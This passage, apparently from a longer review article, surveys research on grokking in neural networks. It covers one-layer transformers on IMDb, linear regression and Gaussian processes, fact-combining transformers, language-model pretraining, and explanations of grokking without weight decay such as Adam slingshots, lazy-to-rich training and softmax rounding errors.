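Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, applied the same recipe to one-layer transformers, with starting weights enlarged tenfold and a weight decay of 0.01. On IMDb, the network soon fitted its training reviews, but its test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until it jumped to about 87% after about 350,000 steps. If the learning rates were the same, the formula would predict a delay about 130 times as long as the one in *Omnigrok*, mostly because the weight decay was a hundred times weaker. The observed delay was about 350 times as long, which is a reasonable match for two different kinds of network.

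Zhu and colleagues also looked for a critical data size, which they define as the smallest training set with which the network fits the training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy. Varma's critical size is instead the one at which two circuits are equally efficient. Test accuracy rose gradually with the size of the IMDb subset, from about 67% to about 80%. On Yelp, a larger collection of reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth reduced performance by only about 5%. More data helped, but these results do not show a threshold below which the network only memorises.

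Zhu and colleagues also report that larger models need more data to generalise, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the critical size for modular addition falls as networks grow. The two groups used different definitions, and Zhu's networks all started with enlarged weights, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, the relation between model size and critical size does not carry over simply from arithmetic to text. The networks in Zhu's experiments labelled reviews and did not predict text, despite the paper's title.

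### What the circuit-efficiency theory adds

Varma and colleagues call the results of *Omnigrok* on ordinary tasks "consistent with our theory". They expect such tasks to have efficient generalising circuits, which are slow to learn when the initial weights are enlarged.

This interpretation was made after the fact. *Omnigrok* appeared before the efficiency theory, which does not predict how much larger the weights must be or how long the delay should last. Varma and colleagues experimented on algorithmic tasks and did not measure the efficiency of any circuit for images, reviews or molecules. They expected realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds, which fits the more gradual rises on these datasets, but they stated this after those results were public. The theory also relies on weight decay, so it does not cover the QM9 run.

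### Models without circuits

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Jack Miller, Charles O'Neill and Thang Bui looked for grokking in models that have no layers and therefore no circuits to form. One was linear regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. They trained it on two points, each described by a number, its square, its cube and the sine of 100 times the number. Only the number itself was a useful feature. They set its starting weight to 0.0005 and the other three weights to 0.9.

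The model fitted its two training points early. Its accuracy on new points was much lower from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000. By about epoch 2,000 it was close to the training accuracy, although it did not reach 100% in every run. The model did not grok without weight decay. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that linear regression needed a very specific set-up.

Grokking in Gaussian processes required less special setup. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at known points, giving more weight to nearby ones. Training adjusts a few settings, such as how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Miller and colleagues observed late generalisation on two classification tasks, including a parity task with three relevant inputs and 37 irrelevant ones. The grokking again disappeared when they removed the complexity penalty.

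In a third experiment, they fitted a sine wave from three starting points. Only the model that started with low error and high complexity grokked. There was no spherical zone of good solutions like the one *Omnigrok* describes, so they propose a more general mechanism in which training first reaches a complex solution that fits the data, because it is easier to reach, and the penalty then slowly moves the model towards a simpler one.

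They also trained small neural networks on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, adding 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs to make the useful information harder to find. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. A network can use such bits to tell the training examples apart in ways that do not help on new ones.

Miller and colleagues report that Noam Levi, Alon Beck and Yohai Bar-Sinai (2023) studied an even simpler case, in which one linear model learns to copy another. They proved that a large gap between training and test accuracy can arise when the inputs are random and normally distributed. They describe the model in their paper's title as one that "groks without understanding".

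All these models grok by the definition based on learning curves. Whether this is the same phenomenon as grokking in arithmetic depends on what causes the delay. In Miller's linear model, the delay is the time the penalty takes to remove weight that the experimenters put on useless features. The MNIST runs with enlarged weights may be similar, since their excess norm also comes from the experimenters. In modular addition, the excess norm builds up while the network memorises, and the network then forms a new computation from parts it did not have at the start, which a linear model cannot do because its features are fixed.

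These results show that a delay can occur without circuits, though circuits may still matter where they exist. They also weaken any argument that infers a hidden rule or new understanding from the shape of the curves alone.

### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun and colleagues claim that grokking is widespread in ordinary networks, but they use the word for a different delay, in accuracy on adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes chosen to make the network fail. After each training update, they altered the test images with a standard method that uses the network's gradients to find such changes, and they limited how much any pixel's value could change.

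In one run, an 18-layer image network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy on ordinary test images rose in the usual way, but its accuracy on the attacked images began to rise only after about 10,000 steps and had almost caught up by step 200,000. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness, and they also found it in several other image networks and in a 12-layer transformer that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. They applied the changes to the transformer's embeddings, because letters cannot change by small amounts. All these networks started from standard weights, and most had no weight decay. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrates the same delay on MNIST in a network whose layers add their inputs to their outputs.

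Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the geometry of ReLU networks. Each neuron switches on or off at a boundary in input space, and the network's output is linear between boundaries. They estimate the density of boundaries around a data point by placing a small frame of points around it and counting the neurons that switch within the frame. In most runs, this density fell, rose while the network fitted its training data, then fell again as the boundaries moved away from the data and towards the borders between classes. Small changes to an image then cross fewer boundaries.

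The final fall always came before robustness, which makes it a candidate progress measure. But Humayun and colleagues do not know why the boundaries move so late, so their account describes the delay but does not explain its length.

The word "always" in their title is too strong. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over each batch and is common in image networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Weight decay also did not have the effect that the weight-norm theory predicts for delayed generalisation. Raising it from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 it made robustness come earlier or later depending on the amount. None of the theories described earlier made predictions about adversarial examples, so delayed robustness neither confirms nor refutes them.

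### Combining facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports delayed generalisation in the original sense in a larger transformer. The network had to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife is born in" with "1964". Wang and colleagues generated random facts of this kind about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others, and trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on the single facts and many of the combinations.

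Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when the network answered at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations correctly. Accuracy on those combinations became almost perfect after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. The network could not answer any combined question about a separate group of facts that it had only seen individually, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced this failure to the generalising circuit. Its lower layers find the intermediate entity (Michelle), and its upper layers look up the second fact about her. Facts that never served as a second step in training are not stored in the upper layers, so the network cannot use them for that step.

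Wang and colleagues explain the late generalisation by circuit efficiency. If A is the number of single facts and φ is the ratio of combined to single facts in training, the memorising circuit stores (1 + φ)A facts. The generalising circuit stores at most 2A, because it needs one copy of the single facts for each of its two steps. At φ = 7.2, the value in the main run, memorising requires at least four times as much storage. A larger φ should therefore speed up generalisation, and it did. At φ = 18, the network answered 96.7% of the unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Stronger weight decay also made it generalise sooner, as the theory implies. Wang and colleagues did not measure the norm of each circuit, so the count of stored facts is only a stand-in for efficiency.

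They argue that their results contradict the idea of a critical dataset size. When they enlarged the dataset by adding entities and kept φ fixed, the number of passes through the data between fitting and generalising did not change. But adding entities also adds facts that the generalising circuit has to store, so both circuits grow in proportion. Varma and colleagues derived the critical size for a rule whose generalising circuit does not have to grow with the dataset. That assumption fails in this experiment, so the result does not contradict their efficiency argument.

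How the network answers before it groks is less certain. Wang and colleagues infer that it mostly links the whole question to its answer without finding the intermediate entity. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, on questions that combine facts in familiar ways, a network that has not grokked already follows the same path as one that has. If so, grokking fits memorised facts into a structure that already exists. That study used a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, which may explain the disagreement.

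This is the strongest case of grokking in a language-like setting, but it uses random facts and an exact rule for combining them, not natural text. It extends grokking to a larger network and a more complex algorithmic task.

### Language-model pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It usually trains on each passage about once, so it has no small, fixed training set to fit before it generalises. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark wrote that they had not seen clear signs of grokking in large language models. They suggested that the best representation of language might be too messy for grokking, or that a pretrained model does not have to learn representations from scratch for each task.

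Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They examined ten of its saved versions in four areas: mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed stable. They measured generalisation by scores on benchmark questions, after briefly fine-tuning each version to follow instructions.

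They report "local grokking" rather than one general delay. The model's scores on some groups of questions rise long after the loss on related training passages has levelled off. On mathematics, the groups that the model memorised later also had longer delays.

The method produces part of this pattern. Li and colleagues grouped the training passages by the step at which their loss became stable, and the benchmark questions by the step from which the model answered them consistently. This sorting creates the plateau in the loss curve and the jump in the accuracy curve. The jump does come after the plateau, which is a real finding, but they made this more likely by concentrating on the passages that the model memorised earliest. A low loss also means something different here, because the model can predict a passage accurately before it has seen it. They acknowledge that earlier work might call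 this generalisation.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li's study because it lacks the usual kind of held-out data and its fine-tuning may affect the results. They instead tested whether models with 35 million to 130 million parameters preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one, such as "Paula references Robert" over "Paula reference Robert". They called a pair exposed if the key phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise.

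The 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on unexposed pairs. Their preference for the correct sentence, measured as a difference in log-probability, mostly grew over the same period, so the improvement is not an artefact of counting right answers. When Muckatira and colleagues reassigned the pairs at random, the lag usually did not appear.

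However, these results cover only five of the 67 sets of pairs in the grammar test. Most of the others were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for the method, and the researchers dropped a sixth suitable set from the main analysis because it showed no lag. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, and the random reassignment does not control for this. A pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps of training, so the model may have reached 80% before it was trained on that phrase.

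Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking and stress that the unexposed pairs may follow grammar that appeared in other training sentences. Accuracy on both groups rose within 2,000 steps. This is closer to learning familiar examples slightly sooner than to grokking, in which a model fits its training set but fails on unseen data for a long time. Their models never went through such a period.

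## Grokking without weight decay

Both theories of the delay depend on weight decay. Without it, the *Omnigrok* formula gives an infinite delay, and the weight penalty that Varma's theorem balances against the training loss disappears. Yet some networks grok even though nothing in the training rule shrinks their weights.

### Conflicting results

In the best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay, and it took close to a million steps to generalise. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, saw no grokking on modular arithmetic unless they used regularisation such as weight decay or dropout.

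Part of the disagreement comes from how long researchers train their networks. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports the mean grokking time of networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together, with three runs at each weight decay strength.

| Weight decay | Mean steps to grok (addition) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
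| 0.1 | 97,967 |
| 0 | never |

At the weaker settings, halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait before generalisation, so a network without any could easily need more than the 250,000 steps of the longest runs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five networks trained on addition modulo 31 without weight decay generalised within 15,000 passes through the training set, whereas every network with a small weight decay did. Power's network had barely begun to generalise after about 11,000 passes, so it would also have counted as a failure if its run had stopped soon after that.

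The amount of data and the random starting weights matter too. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on networks with only 12,000 parameters, trained on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% grokked, compared with 90% at a weight decay of 0.1 and none at 1. Nanda's main networks were trained on only 30% of the table, which makes generalising without weight decay much harder. Longer training and more data make grokking without weight decay more likely, but they do not explain what drives it.

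### The slingshot mechanism

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment without weight decay and recorded the norm of the network's last layer. The network fitted its training set by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. In the meantime, the norm repeatedly grew rapidly and then levelled off. While it grew, the training loss stayed low and the network's internal values hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, its internal values changed quickly and the norm levelled off. Test accuracy typically jumped at these transitions.

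The cause appears to lie in Adam, the optimiser. Adam changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a moving average of the weight's gradient, v is a moving average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the gradients shrink, the denominator shrinks with them, so the steps can stay large even where the loss is almost flat.

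Thilak and colleagues illustrate how Adam can become unstable, using a bowl-shaped loss and a simplified version of the optimizer. This version is certain to reach the bottom only if the bowl's curvature is below 2ε/η. At their settings (ε = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001), this limit is 0.00002, whereas the limit for plain gradient descent is 2,000. They suggest that the norm grows until the surface becomes too curved for Adam, which then abruptly moves the weights to a different region. In their networks, the curvature did peak at the transitions.

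Two experiments link these slingshots to grokking. When Thilak and colleagues increased ε, the networks had fewer slingshots and grokked later. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and had not generalised after 500,000 steps. They also trained the same transformer with stochastic gradient descent, which does not divide its updates by the size of recent gradients. It had not generalised after 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

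The account predicts that grokking without weight decay should depend on the optimiser and on ε, and that test accuracy should rise during bursts of instability. Neither the weight-norm theory nor the efficiency theory predicts this. But a large ε also slows all learning once the gradients become small, so the first experiment does not separate the effect of the slingshots from the effect of slower learning.

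Networks can also generalise without slingshots. Thilak's networks generalised much sooner with weight decay. They also generalised when the researchers rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length, in some cases without instability. Thilak and colleagues conclude that keeping the norm from growing without limit may matter most. If so, slingshots are a substitute for weight decay that adaptive optimisers accidentally produce, and both can cause grokking.

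### From lazy to rich training

Slingshots cannot explain every case, because some networks grok with plain gradient descent. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23. They used squared-error loss, without weight decay or an adaptive optimiser. The network grokked while its weight norm rose.

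They attribute the delay to the early phase that Lyu and colleagues had described, in which a network behaves like a kernel predictor. In this "lazy" phase, the weights w move so little from their starting values $w_0$ that the output f for an input x changes almost in proportion to the movement:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

In the early phase of training, the network relies on its starting features. It then enters a "rich" phase, in which the features change. Lyu's proof relied on weight decay to end the early phase. Kumar and colleagues argue that the early phase can end without weight decay because, when the starting features suit the task badly, the weights have to move so far to fit the training set that the features no longer stay nearly fixed.

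In their main example, the answer is half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The starting features favour linear functions, so a lazy network needs roughly D² examples to learn the square, while a network that adapts its features needs closer to D. Grokking should therefore appear when the number of examples is between these two amounts. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised with little delay. During the delay, the test loss rose because the network was using linear functions that the answer did not contain.

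Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. A small α eliminated grokking, even on handwritten digits where enlarged starting weights had caused it, without any change to those starting weights. They conclude that large starting weights delay generalisation only because they make training lazy.

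This separation is not entirely clean. By Lyu's scaling rule, enlarging every weight also multiplies the output by a constant, and in Kumar's experiments α and the starting scale have matching effects. A supporter of the weight-norm theory could say that α changes the critical norm, but the rising norm in Kumar's networks is harder for that theory to explain.

A more distinctive prediction is that the choice of answers alone can produce grokking. Kumar and colleagues took random inputs and ranked possible sets of answers by how easily the network's starting features could fit them. The network generalised at once on the easiest set, grokked on the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th. Neither the weight norm nor circuit efficiency predicts this ordering from the starting features. Kumar and colleagues' account could also explain why, in the QM9 run, a network with enlarged weights generalised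 late without weight decay.

In Nanda's transformer, trained with AdamW, reducing α to 0.15 nearly removed the delay. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed it, and a larger α brought it back. The 2025 paper *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* also treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the phase change. It reviews findings that the change comes much later and less sharply without weight decay.

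But Kumar and colleagues also found that this transformer stopped behaving like a lazy network almost immediately and still grokked. They therefore call the transition from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. It explains cases that the older theories cannot and suggests a different role for large starting weights, but it leaves most of the delay in Nanda's network unexplained.

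### Rounding errors in the softmax

Kumar's examples without weight decay used squared error on shallow networks. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that deeper networks, and networks trained with the usual classification loss, did not generalise without regularisation at any value of α they tried. They attribute this to the way computers round numbers.

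The classification loss depends on the margin m, which measures how far the right answer's logit lies above those of all the wrong answers combined:

$$m = z_c-\ln\sum_{k\ne c}e^{z_k},\qquad \text{loss}=\ln(1+e^{-m})$$

A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so once m exceeds about 16.6, adding $e^{-m}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss on that example is then zero, and so is the gradient on the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the limit at 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for a common 16-bit format. Networks can come close to these limits even with weight decay. For example, the test loss of Nanda's main network corresponds to a margin of about 15.2.

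Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs never improved on unseen pairs. Those trained on more pairs began to generalise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. With 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, the collapse came later and the networks generalised further. Precision and dataset size therefore help explain why some researchers see grokking without regularisation and others do not.

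#### Why the margins grow

The margins grow because, as in Varma's theory, larger logits lower the training loss without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. After their networks had fitted the training set, the updates to the output layer pointed close to the direction that only scales up the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Weight decay pulls the weights in the opposite direction, which would explain why it so reliably causes grokking. Squared error has a similar effect, because it penalises logits that overshoot their target.

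An L1 penalty opposes this growth less well. It shrinks every weight by the same amount, which may not be enough to stop the largest weights from growing, since scaling enlarges them most. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Nanda could not produce grokking in transformers with L1.

They tested the account with two changes to training. The first replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

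$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0\end{cases}$$

This function, called StableMax, gives the right answer a probability of 47% when its logit is 100 and the logits of the 112 wrong answers are 0. With the ordinary softmax, 32-bit arithmetic would round the right answer's probability to 1. Networks trained with StableMax on 40% of the addition table grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. Their output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in Nanda's networks.

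The second change, ⊥Grad, keeps only the part of the gradient g at right angles to the weights θ:

$$g_\perp = g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

If every update is at right angles to the weights, the network can no longer lower its loss simply by scaling them up. With this rule and plain gradient descent, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Such updates can only increase the weight norm, so it never fell during that run. This result contradicts any theory in which the norm has to shrink before a network generalises.

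Neither the weight-norm theory nor the efficiency theory predicts that more precise arithmetic alone should let a network generalise further. StableMax is a less clean test because it changes the loss as well as the rounding, and the new loss may account for part of the generalisation by favouring different solutions.

Barron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoided this problem by rewriting the calculation to compute the ordinary softmax loss accurately. They trained two-layer networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy rose to 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margins reached the 32-bit limit. With the accurate calculation, it kept rising to 85%. Rounding errors therefore explain much of the failure, though these networks still did not fully generalise.

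#### An explanation for slingshots

Rounding errors also seem to cause slingshots. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that using 64-bit numbers for just the logits and loss makes the spikes vanish. In Barron and colleagues' account, when all the examples in a batch pass the limit, the gradients almost disappear, and Adam's average of their squares decays towards zero. Eventually a few examples slip back below the limit and their gradients return. Adam then divides these gradients by a tiny number and takes a huge step.

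This could also explain Thilak's results with different values of ε, since a larger ε slows the growth of the margins before they reach the limit. It may explain part of the disagreement between Power and Nanda as well. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's group computed the loss with 64-bit numbers, which would have removed the slingshots that may have helped networks like Power's grok.

Whether slingshots help seems to depend on the network. In the run on a² + b², a single spike destroyed most of what the network had learned. Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes can be useful in networks with layer normalisation and no weight decay. In these networks, larger weights don't enlarge the logits but make each update relatively smaller, so a spike acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate. They did not test this in such a network. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning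 Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Clare Lyle and colleagues also stress the relative size of updates, and call the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

Prieto's account replaces one part of the weight-norm theory, the claim that the norm has to fall. Prieto and colleagues believe that gradient descent leads to grokking by default unless softmax collapse stops it, but they do not explain why a network that can keep learning should prefer the rule to its memorised answers.

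### Implicit regularisation as a reply

Varma and colleagues anticipated the problem. They suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, through implicit regularisation, and that weight decay may add to this effect. If so, grokking would slow down as weight decay weakens but could still occur without it.

Prieto and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that gives the idea some support. It covers classification networks whose outputs grow as a fixed power of their weights. After such a network has fitted its training set, gradient descent keeps increasing its margin for a given weight norm. This is close to Varma's definition of efficiency, so training could favour an efficient circuit while the total norm rises.

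The effect may be extremely slow. Thilak and colleagues cite a result by Daniel Soudry and colleagues that the margin of a linear classifier improves at a rate of about 1/ln t after t steps. If the remaining gap shrinks at that rate, it only halves between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Rounding errors can stop the process long before it finishes.

Kumar and colleagues reject the efficiency explanation for their own networks because the generalising solution had a larger norm than the starting weights. This is a strong objection for squared error, because any solution that fits the training set must produce nearly the same outputs there, so a larger norm means lower efficiency. For the classification loss, a rising norm is not enough to refute the theory, because the logits also grow and efficiency compares norms at equal logits. This weakens the conclusion that Singh and colleagues draw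 from the rising norm of their distilled networks. Their result shows that the norm does not have to fall, but not that the generalising circuit was less efficient.

Nobody seems to have tested the reply directly by training without weight decay and measuring how much norm each circuit needs to produce the same logits. Thilak, Kumar and Prieto all tracked the norm of whole layers or networks. The weight-decay sweep in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* allows a rough check on whether implicit regularisation adds to the effect of weight decay. If it supplied a constant extra pull, that pull would matter more as weight decay weakened, so halving the weight decay would less than double the grokking time. When weight decay fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the time rose by a factor of 2.2. Any constant pull was therefore too weak to detect in those networks, but implicit regularisation may not be constant,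 because it depends on a training loss that keeps shrinking.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network that had grokked a task with nested brackets and then continued training without weight decay. Its accuracy fell by only 0.009, and the paper concludes that weight decay compresses the solution but does not drive generalisation. However, the experiment shows only that the network could keep the rule without weight decay. It does not show whether the network could have found the rule without it.

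With much longer training, networks can also lose a rule they have learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay grokked while its norm kept rising, and its test accuracy later collapsed, a phenomenon called anti-grokking. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) places the generalising phase at about a million steps and the collapse at about ten million, and reports that accuracy fell much less with a weight decay of 0.01.

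If implicit regularisation steadily favoured an efficient generalising circuit, the network should not have lost it, so the collapse is evidence against the simplest version of Varma's reply. Rounding errors may also explain the collapse, since they caused a sudden loss of accuracy in Barron's networks. Repeating these long runs with an accurate softmax would help to show whether rounding errors were the cause.
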